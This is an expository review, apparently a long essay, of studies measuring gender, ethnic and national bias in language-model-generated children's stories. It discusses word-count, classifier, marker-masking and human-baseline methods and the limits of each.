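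In stories for "African-American" parents, the hero is often called Kofi, a name that the Akan people of Ghana traditionally give to boys born on a Friday. The name's correlation with this group is 0.60 in GPT-4o's stories, 0.75 in Llama 3's and 0.63 in Mixtral's. Llama 3's list also has Akua and Kwame, two more Akan names, and its most strongly correlated word for these American families is "Africa" (0.77).

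Two labels with nearly the same meaning can also lead to different stories. The setting was a magical place in 74.1% of the stories for "White" parents, but in 40.7% of those for "European-American" parents. About half of the European-American stories took place somewhere green, compared with 22.2% of the White ones. The result of a comparison would therefore depend on which label was used for the Western side.

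The ethnic labels also matter for the paper's main conclusion about culture, that stories for non-Western children put far more emphasis on heritage, tradition and family. The strongest evidence for this in the word lists concerns minorities rather than nations. Among the words describing the protagonist, "heritage" has a correlation of 0.48 with Jewish parents and 0.38 with African-American ones. "Tradition" reaches 0.42 for Jewish parents, and "family" 0.25 for Latino ones. Many of these parents live in Western countries, and African-Americans do by definition. None of the three words is among the top six for any of the six regions, where the highest correlations are only 0.10, for "wise" in Africa and "pure" in Asia. The full text gives some support for a difference between countries, since it links "ancient" with the Middle East and "wisdom" with Africa and the developing countries.

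Studies should therefore name countries in their prompts, report each country separately and combine the figures only when they are similar. A vague regional label is worth testing separately because some parents will use it, but its results don't describe the countries it covers. Even a country can be too broad. *TALES* (2025), a study of stories set in India, used prompts that named the reader's own city, town or village.

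### Poor and wealthy characters

Most stories in *Biased Tales* don't indicate whether the family is rich or poor. In those that do, family wealth doesn't closely follow national income. Among the 25 usable countries, the stories for Iran (16.3%) and Egypt (15.6%) have the highest shares of wealthy families, which Rooein and colleagues attribute to the princes. The stories for the Philippines have the highest share of poor families, at 12.6%. Only 1.5% of the Egyptian, Iranian and Iraqi stories are about poor families.

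In an earlier study, from 2023, Naous and colleagues found almost the opposite for Arab characters. They gave models, including GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, which was trained specifically for Arabic, a prompt in Arabic, "Generate a story about a character named", followed by an Arab or a Western name. They took the names from a large collection they had built from an online database and web pages, with separate lists for men and women. They used a program to extract the adjectives from the stories and calculated an odds ratio for each one. They then checked the 50 adjectives that leaned most towards each group of names for those that express a stereotypical trait.

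"Poor" was consistently more typical of stories about Arab characters across the models, while "wealthy" was more likely in stories about Western characters. The models also described Arab characters with more adjectives for traditional attitudes. They used more words for dominance when describing men with Arab names, and more words for benevolence when describing women with Arab names. They described Western characters with more words for likeability and high status. When Naous and colleagues read the stories, they found many Arab characters "born into a poor and modest family", an opening less common for Western characters.

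The researchers looked only at the extremes and then picked out the adjectives that fitted known stereotypes, so their method shows that such words exist but not how much of the total difference they make up. Chance is unlikely to explain "poor", even though rare words tend to get more extreme odds ratios, because the word recurred in different models and the researchers confirmed the pattern by reading the texts.

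Arab and Western names are not directly comparable in an Arabic story, because a character called Ahmed is a local and one called John is a foreigner. Arabic texts about people with Western names may be mostly about footballers, film stars and scientists, while those about people with Arab names cover everyone from ministers to farmers. A model could learn to make John rich from that difference alone. Running the same names through an English prompt would help show whether the association comes from the names or the language.

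This is also one reason the two studies can disagree about poverty without either being wrong. Naous and colleagues also used older models and left the kind of story open instead of asking for a bedtime story. The finding that Arab characters are poor therefore applies to particular models and prompts from 2023, and the Egyptian princes show that it doesn't hold for every story a model writes about the region. Bhatt and colleagues still found negative associations in later work. In their stories for 193 nationalities, the countries whose typical words were offensive lie mostly in Africa and West Asia.

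### Trains, pines and olive trees

Rettberg and Wigers treated each of 236 countries and territories separately rather than grouping them by region. They generated 50 stories for each one with gpt-4o-mini in January 2025, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The 11,800 stories were not specifically for children.

The odd word "potential" was there because, without it, the model often summarised existing novels in early tests and usually wrote in the country's language instead of English in later ones. The word only partly helped, since the model still wrote most of the French, German and Indonesian stories in those languages. The main word counts include only English words, so they underestimate how often common words such as "heart" appear in the stories for these countries.

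"Heart" was the most frequent word overall, followed by "story", "feel", "spirit" and "village". The frequency of "heart" was similar in most countries, while "spirit", "village" and "tree" varied widely. Rettberg and Wigers didn't test these differences statistically. They also counted every use of a word, so a few repetitive stories can raise a country's count. Titles are a useful check because each story has only one.

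The American stories have their own clichés. "Train" was among their five most frequent words, and 23 of the 50 titles began with "The Last Train", including 14 called "The Last Train Home". The trains usually appear in stories about a small town that has lost its railway or its young people. Rettberg and Wigers found an emphasis on heritage and tradition in all the countries they examined, including the United States and Norway. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that models associate tradition only with non-Western families, at least outside bedtime stories.

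Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories were called "The Whispering Pines", and the heroine was typically a Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin who walks into a deep forest near a fjord. Rettberg and Wigers, of the University of Bergen, point out that Freya is a very rare name in Norway and that towering pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. They conclude that the model writes about most countries from an outsider's perspective. The pines aren't specific to Norway, since "whispering pines" was the most frequent noun phrase in the stories for Andorra, a small country in the Pyrenees.

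Some regional differences are only differences in wording. "Village" was most frequent in the stories for Malawi and rare in the American ones, which have small towns instead. A list of marker words would include "village" for Malawi and "town" for the United States, although both are the same kind of close-knit place with the same role in the plot.

The same word can also be used differently in stories about different countries. "Stand" was far more frequent in the Palestinian stories than in those for other countries. To see why, Rettberg and Wigers used word trees, diagrams that show which words follow a given word. People in the Palestinian stories stand together, stand firm and stand up for something, while people in the Norwegian stories mostly just stand somewhere. Olive trees were a constant symbol in the Palestinian stories and also very common in the Israeli ones, so they distinguish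 both sets from the Norwegian stories but hardly from each other.

Counts of frequent words also can't show which expected words are missing. The Palestinian stories include soldiers, army patrols and in one case a refugee camp, but words such as "attack", "gun" and "kill" are absent, and the villagers respond with murals, festivals and tree planting. Rettberg and Wigers think this restraint probably comes both from the way a model averages its training text and from OpenAI's efforts to keep violent content out, but their data can't separate the two. To measure the missing words, a researcher would need to compare the stories with other texts, such as fiction by Palestinian writers.

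## Testing whether the differences go deeper than single words

Word counts don't show how a word is used. "Dragon" counts the same whether the dragon burns down a village or carries a lost boy home. "Love" can be a mother's feeling for her daughter, a princess's reason for marrying or a boy's enthusiasm for football. In a simple count, "Amina was not afraid" adds to the count of fear words. A story for a daughter can also contain many words like "brave" and "rescued" because her brother does all the rescuing.

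Some of these problems have partial fixes. Muthukumarana and colleagues analysed the grammar of each sentence and checked neighbouring words for negations, so that they could leave negated words out of their counts. This excluded "afraid" in "not afraid", but they didn't count the phrase as courage. They also counted the words for all characters together, so the brother's bravery would still raise the total for daughters.

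Other software labels who performs each action (the agent) and who is on the receiving end. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applied it to stories of up to 30 words that GPT-4 wrote about men and women in places such as kitchens and garages. Amina is the agent in both "Amina rescued the dragon" and "Amina waited for her brother", so a heroine who only waits, watches and thanks people could score as high as one who fights.

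### Asking a second model to read the story

The usual remedy is to have a second model read each story and list the hero's traits and the setting. To check the lists in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, two annotators scored each item 2 if the story clearly supported it, 1 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't. 85.6% of the items had at least partial support, so about one in seven had none. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.618, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would have agreed on 60% of the items by chance, a kappa of 0.618 would mean they agreed on about 85%. The annotators judged only the items on the lists, so the check doesn't measure how many traits the model missed.

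Errors that are equally common for girls and boys mostly make real differences look smaller. Errors that depend on gender are more serious because they can create a difference that isn't in the stories. The second model might list "gentle" for a girl who speaks quietly but not for a boy who does the same, and an overall figure like 85.6% wouldn't reveal this. A researcher could test for it by swapping the names and pronouns in a few hundred finished stories and extracting the traits again. Any change beyond the normal variation between runs would come from the second model.

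The labelling instructions also affect the results. Rooein and colleagues had GPT-4o choose exactly one landscape for each story, so a forest on a mountainside had to count as either greenery or mountain. Their published agreement figures cover the lists of attributes but not the landscape labels.

A second model can also answer questions about the plot. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, a study of age. They collected 594 stories about everyday topics from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, using prompts that specified an older adult, a younger adult or just "a person". Claude Opus 5.5 then recorded who solved the main problem and who helped, without being told which prompt or model a story came from. Older protagonists solved the problem themselves in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that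 could be due to chance. In the stories about older adults, a younger character helped the protagonist about 55% of the time, and someone their own age helped 8% of the time.

The sentence in the study's title comes from one of Llama's stories. A word count would probably treat "eager" as a sign of agency, but "despite her age" presents Margaret's eagerness as unusual for an older woman. Sojib and colleagues found this pattern by reading the stories.

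Models are less reliable when they judge how much of a quality a story has. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave GPT Astra-6 the 50 pairs of stories that their three readers had compared. The readers' agreement with one another on agency, warmth, ability and family was 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with their median score was only 0.18 to 0.36, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Researchers therefore need to check even a recent model's judgments against human readers before using it on thousands of stories.

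### Predicting the prompt from the story

A prediction test can detect differences without a list of traits. The researcher trains a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on stories labelled with their condition, then uses it to predict the condition of stories it hasn't seen. If it does better than guessing, the stories differ between conditions in some way, perhaps through combinations of words that are too weak to stand out individually.

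Rooein and colleagues deleted "girl", "boy" and "child", turned each story into a list of tf-idf scores and trained a small neural network on these scores. They divided the stories into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three models' stories combined.

| What the classifier had to identify | Always guessing the most common class | Classifier |
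|---|---|---|
| Child's gender (daughter, son or child) | 33.4 | 57.7 |
| Parent's role (mother, father or parent) | 33.4 | 40.9 |
| Developed or developing country | 53.7 | 89.2 |
| Region of the parent's nationality | 30.9 | 73.2 |
| Ethnicity | 16.7 | 85.2 |
| Religion | 30.9 | 42.9 |

The result for gender is stronger than it looks, because the neutral prompts limit how well any classifier can do. Suppose half of the stories for "my child" are about a girl, half are about a boy, and the stories otherwise resemble those for daughters and sons. A classifier that always recognised the hero's gender would get only two thirds of the stories right. A table of which classes the actual classifier confused would show whether this happened.

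It is less clear what the classifier relied on. Names such as Lily and Amir apparently stayed in the text, as did "princess", and a name alone can be enough to classify a story. In the study of age, for example, Gemini called 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur. "Mother" and "father" also seem to have stayed in, which may explain the small gain for the parent's role. Removing names, pronouns and family words would show whether the stories differ in other ways.

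The 89.2% figure for developed and developing countries needs more caution. The 53.7% baseline fits a split that counts 22 countries as developing and includes in the developed group the 1,755 stories apparently misfiled under the United States, Britain and Italy. Those stories, whose prompts named no country, would make up over two thirds of that group. The classifier may therefore have learned mainly to tell stories for a named developing country from stories for no particular country. Without the misfiled stories, always guessing "developing" would be right 78.6% of the time.

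The religion labels have a similar fault. Each religion had the same number of prompts, so the baseline should be 16.7%, as it is for ethnicity. In the word lists for individual models, the entries for Christian, Hindu and Muslim parents are identical to those for "parent", "father" and "mother". The classifier was apparently identifying the parent's role in most cases, which would explain why its accuracy for role and religion is so similar.

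Even with correct labels, a classifier can recognize each developing country separately, for instance by learning that the name Kofi appears in African stories and Linh in Vietnamese ones. To test whether the stories for developing countries have something in common, a researcher should train the classifier without any stories for one country and then test it on that country's stories.

A classifier's high accuracy shows that the stories differ, but it doesn't show that the difference is harmful. A classifier could easily separate two excellent anthologies, one by Egyptian authors and one by German authors, because the first would mention Cairo and the second Berlin. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the details are right. *TALES* lists seven kinds of misrepresentation, including inaccurate traditions, implausible events, clichés and oversimplification, and a story with all seven might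 be especially easy to assign to a country.

A classifier's low accuracy doesn't rule out harm either. Suppose 2% of the stories for daughters warn the heroine against ambition, no story for a son does, and the two sets are otherwise identical. Even the best possible classifier would correctly guess which set a story came from only 51% of the time.

Muthukumarana and colleagues ran a related test on the numbers that Llama 3.2 3B computes internally just before it starts a story. A classifier could tell from these numbers whether the prompt mentioned a daughter or a son in more than 99% of cases, as expected, since the prompt states the gender. The researchers then replaced the numbers for a daughter with those for a son, and the reverse, and counted the words of agency and communion in the resulting stories. The effect on these counts did not differ from that of random changes of the same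 size. Other changes might have had an effect, because the researchers changed only one position in the prompt, at one layer of the model at a time, and the model could still use the rest of the prompt. However, the classifier's accuracy alone does not show that the model used the gender information when writing the stories.

### Removing the marker words

A classifier might recognise Kenyan stories by a few names or by a different plot. Bhatt and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these possibilities. In templated localization, the model puts local names and objects into a plot that stays the same for every country. In holistic localization, the country also shapes the plot, themes and values.

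They illustrate the difference with stories about honesty. In the templated version, Mark in Chicago buys a sandwich after baseball practice and Biren in Bangalore buys a samosa after cricket practice. Both receive too much change and go back to return it. In the holistic version, Biren is a driver in Mumbai who is almost home after a long night when he finds a passenger's bag and turns back to return it.

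The prompt was "Write a children's story about [topic] for a/an [nationality] kid in English." With 125 topics, 193 nationalities and five repeats, each of the five models wrote 120,625 stories. Most of the topics came from frameworks for comparing values across cultures, such as the World Values Survey, so there was reason to expect different plots. The test had four steps:

1. Score how closely each word goes with each nationality, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI).
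2. Train a classifier on complete stories to identify the nationality.
3. Take stories that the classifier hasn't seen, replace the top 1% of each nationality's words with blanks, and test the same classifier without retraining it.
4. Increase the percentage until the classifier does no better than chance.

Bhatt and colleagues measured the classifier's performance with the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if the classifier finds nearly all the stories for each country and rarely assigns a story to the wrong one. On GPT-4o mini's complete stories, the score was 0.968, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. It fell to chance once the top 11% of the vocabulary was blanked out. The same happened at 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9% for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B.

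Gaps make any text harder to classify, so the researchers also blanked out random words. The score then fell more slowly and stayed higher at every percentage than when the marker words were removed. The marker words therefore carried far more information about the country than other words did.

The 11% may still be an underestimate. The classifier was trained on complete stories, in which names often reveal the country, so it may not have learned subtler clues. A classifier trained on stories with blanks might still recognise some countries.

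The percentage is also a share of the distinct words, not of the text's length. If the stories for a country use 3,000 distinct words, 11% is 330 words, which can include much more than names and food. Some may come from the plot. If the Norwegian stories were all about a skiing accident, "ski", "slope" and "avalanche" would be among the marker words, and removing them would hide a real difference in plot. The drop to chance therefore doesn't show by itself that the localization is templated.

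### Comparing the texts that remain

Bhatt and colleagues therefore also removed the marker words and measured how similar the remaining text was. "Kofi chased the goat home" and "Astrid chased the reindeer home" both become "___ chased the ___ home". If the stories follow a template, removing the markers should make them more alike.

One of their measures is the share of all four-word sequences in two stories on the same topic that occur in both stories. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o mini as percentages.

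| Version of the stories | Different countries | Same country |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Marker words removed | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Random words removed | 0.8 | 2.2 |

For all five models, removing the markers made stories for different countries more similar, while removing random words made them less similar. The random words are an imperfect comparison, though, because they can include very common words such as "the". Blanking out such a word in one country's stories but not another's breaks up many shared sequences. A fairer control would use random words that are about as common as the markers.

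Once the markers are removed, stories for different countries share 2.1% of their four-word sequences, while stories from the same prompt, with the same topic and country, share 2.5%. Changing the country therefore made little difference to the remaining wording. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the localization is mainly templated.

However, about 98% of the sequences still differ, so the template isn't a fixed text with gaps to fill. The shared passages the researchers quote are stock phrases. "There lived a young boy named ___" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "___ became a role model" appeared in stories for 192. Stories with quite different plots could contain both phrases.

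Rettberg and Wigers provide better evidence about plots because they read many of their GPT-4o mini stories closely. In the typical American story, a woman returns from the city to her small home town, finds it in decline, organises a community event and decides to stay. In one story for Ghana, smartphones and the city have drawn young people away from their traditions, and the protagonist revives the village with a festival. Norwegian heroines often learn that spirits in the forest threaten the village, but they also usually respond by organising the community. There were exceptions, such as Indian protagonists who want to leave their village for an education, though many of them come back.

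These stories weren't written specifically for children, so the conventions of children's fiction can't fully explain why the plots are so similar. But the researchers didn't count how many stories followed the plot in each country. A larger test could have a second model summarise each plot without names, places or local objects, then check whether a classifier can identify the country from the summary. This test would be prone to the same extraction errors as other methods that rely on a second model.

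The masking results also come from one simple English prompt and models released in 2025 or earlier. A newer model, or a prompt in which a parent describes the family in more detail, might produce more varied plots. Bhatt and colleagues also point out that templated localization can be the right choice when the aim is to keep a story's content and make it more relatable.

### Offensive words among the markers

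Finally, Bhatt and colleagues compared the marker words with SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about nationalities. Language models drafted the entries, and people in the regions concerned and in North America rated them. The researchers used every entry that at least one person from the region had recognised as a stereotype. Offensiveness ratings run from −1 (not offensive) through 0 (neutral) to 5.

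Of the 156 countries in both sets, 61 had at least one marker word on the list. The stereotypes among these markers were rated neutral or not offensive on average for 42 countries and offensive for the other 19, which were mostly in the Global South, especially Africa and West Asia.

Few of the marker words matched the list. In GPT-4o mini's stories, the highest share for any country was 1.9%, for Australia, so an average can depend on very few words. The only example given for Syria is "violent", and the country's average of 3.67 may come from that word alone. The regional pattern also has exceptions, since Serbia and Poland are among the ten countries with the highest averages for this model.

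The comparison also ignores context. "Violent" could describe a character, a storm or a war that a family has escaped, and only the first would match the stereotype about Syrians. Models drafted the list, so it may miss some stereotypes. A researcher would need to read the sentences containing the matching words before calling a country's stories offensive.

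## Comparing with human fiction of the same genre

If children's authors also put more flowers into books for girls than into books for boys, a language model that does the same has learned a convention of the genre. If the difference is larger in the model's stories than in human-written ones, the convention can't fully explain it. Distinguishing these cases requires a human baseline, which most studies of generated bedtime stories lack. Even the newest large comparison, by Muthukumarana and colleagues, uses human children's fiction only as context for its results, not as a baseline.

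The comparison can show whether the model reproduces, amplifies or shrinks the gap between groups found in human fiction. Masoudian and colleagues use "amplification" differently, to mean that a trait in the prompt makes a model's stories more male than the same model's stories without a trait. Their comparison doesn't involve human fiction.

### Matching the stories

The best baseline is fiction by people who answer the same prompt as the model, at the same length and for the same readers. A researcher who uses published books instead has to match them to the model's stories in genre, period, length and audience, because a mismatch in any of these can create or hide a difference between the two.

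*Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (Gala, Khursheed and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gender balance of tropes, or recurring narrative patterns, varies by genre. It covers almost 30,000 tropes from the fan site TV Tropes, with 1.9 million examples from film, television and literature. Each trope's score is the female share of gendered words in its description and examples, divided by the share for the whole site (32%) and expressed in standard deviations from the average trope. "Damsel in Distress" scored 2.7 on the female side and "Evil Genius" 1.3 on the male side. Films and series about sport, war and science fiction used more male tropes, while romances, musicals and horror used more female ones. A model's romances would therefore look feminine next to human war stories even if the model were unbiased. The site is also biased, because volunteers choose the examples. In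 a sample of 256 contributors who gave personal details, 64% were male and the median age was 20.

The publication dates of the comparison books matter because children's books have changed. *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* found that male protagonists were overrepresented overall between 1960 and 2020, but that there was significant progress towards parity. A model compared with older classics could therefore seem to shrink the gap only because the books are old. According to research that Finkley and colleagues cite, female human characters became steadily more common in children's books over the 20th century, but female animal characters did not.

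Adult fiction is a poor substitute for children's books as a baseline. In *What might books be teaching young children about gender?*, Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues tested four gender stereotypes in both. The children's books showed three of them, and more strongly than adult fiction did. They associated women with family rather than careers, with language rather than maths, and with art rather than maths.

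Story length affects the use of gendered pronouns as well as the number of different words. The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) notes that a writer can easily avoid "he" and "she" for three sentences but not for a whole picture book. The same software should score the human and model stories, so that its errors affect both.

### Comparing gaps instead of rates

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024), an older comparison, shows how a model's overall style can hide its bias. It compares 272,600 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to 97,219 story ideas on a forum with 206,226 stories of about 500 words that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same ideas. A program inferred the protagonist's qualities from each story, including qualities the story didn't state. The table gives average scores for the stories told in the third person, measured in standard deviations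 across all the stories. The gap is the female score minus the male score.

| Quality | People: male | People: female | Gap | GPT-3.5: male | GPT-3.5: female | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.43 | −0.38 | +0.05 | 0.34 | 0.47 | +0.13 |
| Active | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.13 |
| Powerful | −0.38 | −0.45 | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.14 | −0.33 | −0.13 | +0.20 |
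| Intellect | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.07 |

GPT-3.5 wrote less about characters' looks than human writers did, but the gap between its women and men is larger. Its heroines score −0.13 on appearance, lower than even the men in the human stories (0.22), so a comparison of heroines alone would show less emphasis on women's looks and miss the wider gap.

Huang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-3.5 show similar biases. The gaps all run in the same direction, but each is larger for GPT-3.5, including the one for dominance, a sixth quality that closely resembles power. This suggests mild amplification, but the researchers didn't test whether the human and GPT-3.5 gaps differ, and some of the differences are only 0.02 or 0.03.

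The human and model stories are also less well matched once they are sorted by protagonist. GPT-3.5 mostly wrote in the third person whatever the prompt, while people often wrote in the first person, so the third-person stories in the two sets come from different mixes of prompts. Comparing female and male protagonists within each prompt would solve this, provided that people and GPT-3.5 had each written about both women and men for that prompt.

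With word counts, the natural measure of amplification is the difference between two log-odds ratios:

A = ln(OR of the model) − ln(OR of the human stories)

A positive result means that the model amplifies the gap, a negative result means that it shrinks the gap, and zero means that it reproduces the gap. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

In the earlier invented example, "flower" appeared in 40% of a model's stories for daughters and 25.5% of its other stories, with a log-odds ratio of 0.67 and a standard error of 0.14 after allowing for repeated prompts. Suppose the human baseline consists of 600 books, and the word appears in 60 of the 200 books for girls (30%) and 80 of the other 400 (20%). The human log-odds ratio is 0.54, with a standard error of 0.20. A is then 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.60. This means the model's odds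 ratio could be between 29% smaller and 83% larger than the human one, so the result is compatible with all three outcomes. Generating more stories would do little to narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the books.

### Talking animals in six models

Finkley and colleagues had a human baseline from almost the same prompt. They gave the models the line "... and then the {animal} said, 'I must go to the {setting}.' Upon arriving, ..." and asked for up to three sentences. An earlier survey by Melanie Walsh and The Pudding had given the line to 1,327 people, always with a river as the setting. Of the 23,800 generated stories, 9,673 had a masculine animal and 513 a feminine one, a ratio of nearly 19 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the survey.

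Those totals include the model stories set on a farm, in a kitchen and in a store. The 5,950 river stories are the fair comparison, and their ratio is about 11 to 1. The often-quoted result that the models were six times less likely to create a feminine character also uses all four settings. In the river stories alone, the figure is just under five times. In the table, "no gender" covers stories that call the animal "it" and stories that only repeat its name. The rows for single models cover all four settings.

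| Author | No gender (%) | Masculine (%) | Feminine (%) | Masculine per feminine | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7 | 39.9 | 13.4 | 3 | 26.5 |
| Six models, river | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 11 | 28.8 |
| Six models, all settings | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 19 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 14 | 37.4 |
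| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 36 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 37 | 61.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 130 | 27.7 |

Whether the models amplify the human gap depends on how it is measured. In the river stories, the gap between the shares of masculine and feminine characters is 28.8 percentage points for the models, slightly more than the 26.5 for people. But among stories that give the character a gender, the character is feminine in 25% of those written by people and 8% of those written by models. For a child looking for heroines, the second comparison is more informative because it isn't affected by how often the stories avoid gender. OLMo 3, an open model, has nearly the human ratio of feminine to masculine characters but a much smaller gap in points, so it could be said to reproduce the human bias or reduce it. GPT-5.1 amplifies the bias on both measures.

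The software that found the pronouns probably makes the models look slightly better than they are. In a check of 200 stories, about a fifth of the stories it labelled feminine were mislabelled, while all its masculine labels were correct.

The baseline has limits too. The respondents were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, who answered through social media or email and could win merchandise. They included 578 women, 413 men and 46 non-binary people, and 290 didn't give their gender. The published age groups omit people in their twenties, who presumably account for most of the 346 respondents missing from the list. The respondents weren't children's authors and weren't asked to write for children. Unlike the models' prompt, their instructions described a study of "predictive tendencies" and asked what the animal did. The baseline therefore shows how these adults continued one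 sentence, and they may tell a bedtime story differently.

### Can neutral language erase female characters?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to avoid gender in ambiguous cases to guard against bias, and argue that this can make the bias worse. A story about "the bear" or "it" offends nobody, but if nearly all the remaining bears are male, a child who hears many such stories will meet almost no females. The avoidance also affects non-binary characters. Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal, compared with about 3% of the stories written by people.

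The river stories support part of this argument. The models left out gender in about 19 more of every 100 stories than people did. Their masculine share was 8.3 points lower than people's, a drop of about a fifth, and their feminine share was 10.6 points lower, a drop of nearly four fifths. The models were also most neutral about the animals that people are most willing to make female. They left 98.7% of birds and 88.6% of cats ungendered, compared with 64.2% and 52.7% for people. They were less likely than people to leave dogs ungendered.

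The comparison between models gives less support to the argument that neutrality causes the loss of female characters. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the second-highest share of feminine characters, whereas GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. If a developer discouraged neutral language, the extra gendered characters might nearly all be male. Finkley and colleagues instead want models to distribute genders more evenly while leaving some characters ambiguous. To test whether neutrality is the cause, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after its later training.

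### Keeping the genre fixed

The animal stories share an opening sentence but are too short to belong clearly to a genre. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared complete short stories in four genres: domestic fiction, romance, science fiction or fantasy, and suspense. For each genre, they chose 50 human stories from a Reddit forum, all from the past year to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. They kept a story only if a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, confirmed the genre its author had given it.

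The same Llama model read each human story and wrote a prompt that could have led to it. Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 then wrote matching stories from these 200 prompts, with the genre stated each time. Seven models answered every prompt three times and GPT-4o mini answered once, which makes 4,400 stories. This method is useful for published fiction, which has no original prompt, but the reconstructed prompt may carry over some of the human author's choices.

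Brei and colleagues classified each protagonist on eight scales, such as whether the character is an archetype or lifelike, and whether the ending settles the character's fate. Across all genres, the models' protagonists were more likely than those written by people to be archetypes and to change during the story. Within each genre, many of the patterns resembled those in the human stories. The clearest exception was that the models' endings settled the protagonist's fate more often.

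Every prompt stated the genre, so the study can't show how much of the resemblance comes from stating it. The human stories averaged about 1,500 tokens, compared with 560 to 1,030 for the models' stories. The classifier was again Llama 3.3 70B, which had also written 600 of the stories. In a test on 100 other stories, it classified 25% of the protagonists as having a settled ending, while human annotators put the figure at 41%.

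CASPER's design could separate the effects of gender and genre in the bedtime stories, although CASPER itself doesn't measure gender. In *Biased Tales*, magical places were more common in stories for daughters than for sons. Fantasy has its own vocabulary and kind of hero, so some of the words associated with girls may come from the choice of fantasy. A researcher could request a fantasy story for every child and see which differences remain. The results without a stated genre would still be worth reporting, since giving daughters more fantasy is itself a difference between stories for girls and boys.

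### What human children's books contain

Researchers have measured gender in several large collections of children's stories written by people, and most of these collections have far more male characters than female ones. The Pudding's count of about 300 popular picture books includes more than 800 animals, of which 66.1% are male and 31.3% female. This ratio of about 2 to 1 is less skewed than the ratio in The Pudding's own survey. The published count leaves out animals that the text refers to only by name, so researchers can compare its ratio of males to females with the models' ratio, but not its very small share of neutral animals.

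The most useful baseline for word counts is the Wisconsin Children's Book Corpus, which Lewis and colleagues built from the full text of 247 popular books for children up to age five. Of the 142 books whose main characters were all male or all female, 94 (two thirds) had male ones. The researchers asked adults to rate 2,373 of the words on a scale from 1 (very masculine) to 5 (very feminine) and sorted the words into 100 groups by meaning. Words for affection, school and food leaned feminine, while words for vehicles, tools and professions leaned masculine.

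Excluding names, pronouns and family words, the average rating was 3.07 in books about female characters and 3.00 in books about male ones. The difference is tiny because most words in any book are neutral. But when other adults read 45 of the books and described the characters, they were more than twice as likely to call female characters "caring" or "quiet", and more than twice as likely to call male ones "playful" or "fun". A small average difference in vocabulary can therefore go with a clear difference in how readers see the characters.

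Lewis and colleagues also estimated who hears these books by counting words such as "son" and "niece" in Amazon reviews. Books with more feminine vocabulary tended to have more girls in their audience, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation between the characters' gender and the audience's gender was 0.53. These audience estimates are the closest human counterpart to a parent's request for a story "for my daughter". Researchers could measure how much more often "flower" appears in books read mostly to girls than in books read mostly to boys, and compare that gap with the one in *Biased Tales*. They would have to obtain the texts themselves, since copyright prevents Lewis and colleagues from publishing the corpus. The gap would reflect which books parents choose as well as what authors write.

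Prize-winning books show similar associations. *Tales and Tropes* (Adukia, Chiril and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,130 of them from the past century and found that, relative to men, women were more closely associated with appearance than with competence, and with family than with business. Books that won awards highlighting underrepresented groups portrayed women no more equitably than winners of the older general awards.

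Fairy tales are a closer comparison for stories about princesses and dragons. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found twice as many male as female characters in 624 tales from seven cultures. Women's actions often involved emotions, looks or the household (weeping, combing, baking), and men's involved work, violence or justice (hunting, destroying, judging). *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023) examined another collection and found that male characters took part in 69% of its 33,577 events. The events most typical of women were domestic tasks such as cleaning and cooking, while success, failure and aggression were most typical of men. But male characters also often supported their parents, particularly their mothers.

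These studies suggest that human writers could be the source of much of the gendered vocabulary in generated stories. They provide little evidence on whether models amplify it, because they use different measurements and cover different kinds of books. They also leave the question of regional words open. For a story about an Egyptian family, the baseline could be books by Egyptian authors or English-language books about Egypt, and the second group may well mention deserts more often. A model could match one baseline and differ sharply from the other, so researchers have to state which they used.

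### Why a biased baseline doesn't excuse a model

A model that reproduces the gender gap in human fiction adds no bias on average, but the gap remains. If two thirds of its heroes are male, as in the human books, girls get half as many heroes of their own gender as boys do. The human baseline helps explain where a pattern comes from. Whether the pattern is acceptable is a separate question, and Adukia and colleagues say they can't specify what the "optimal" representation would be.

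Using books as the standard is also somewhat circular. Models learn from human writing, so if that writing is stereotyped, a model that reproduces the stereotypes will look normal by comparison. Choosing the books from lists of popular or prize-winning titles makes this worse, because those lists reflect the preferences of earlier readers and judges.

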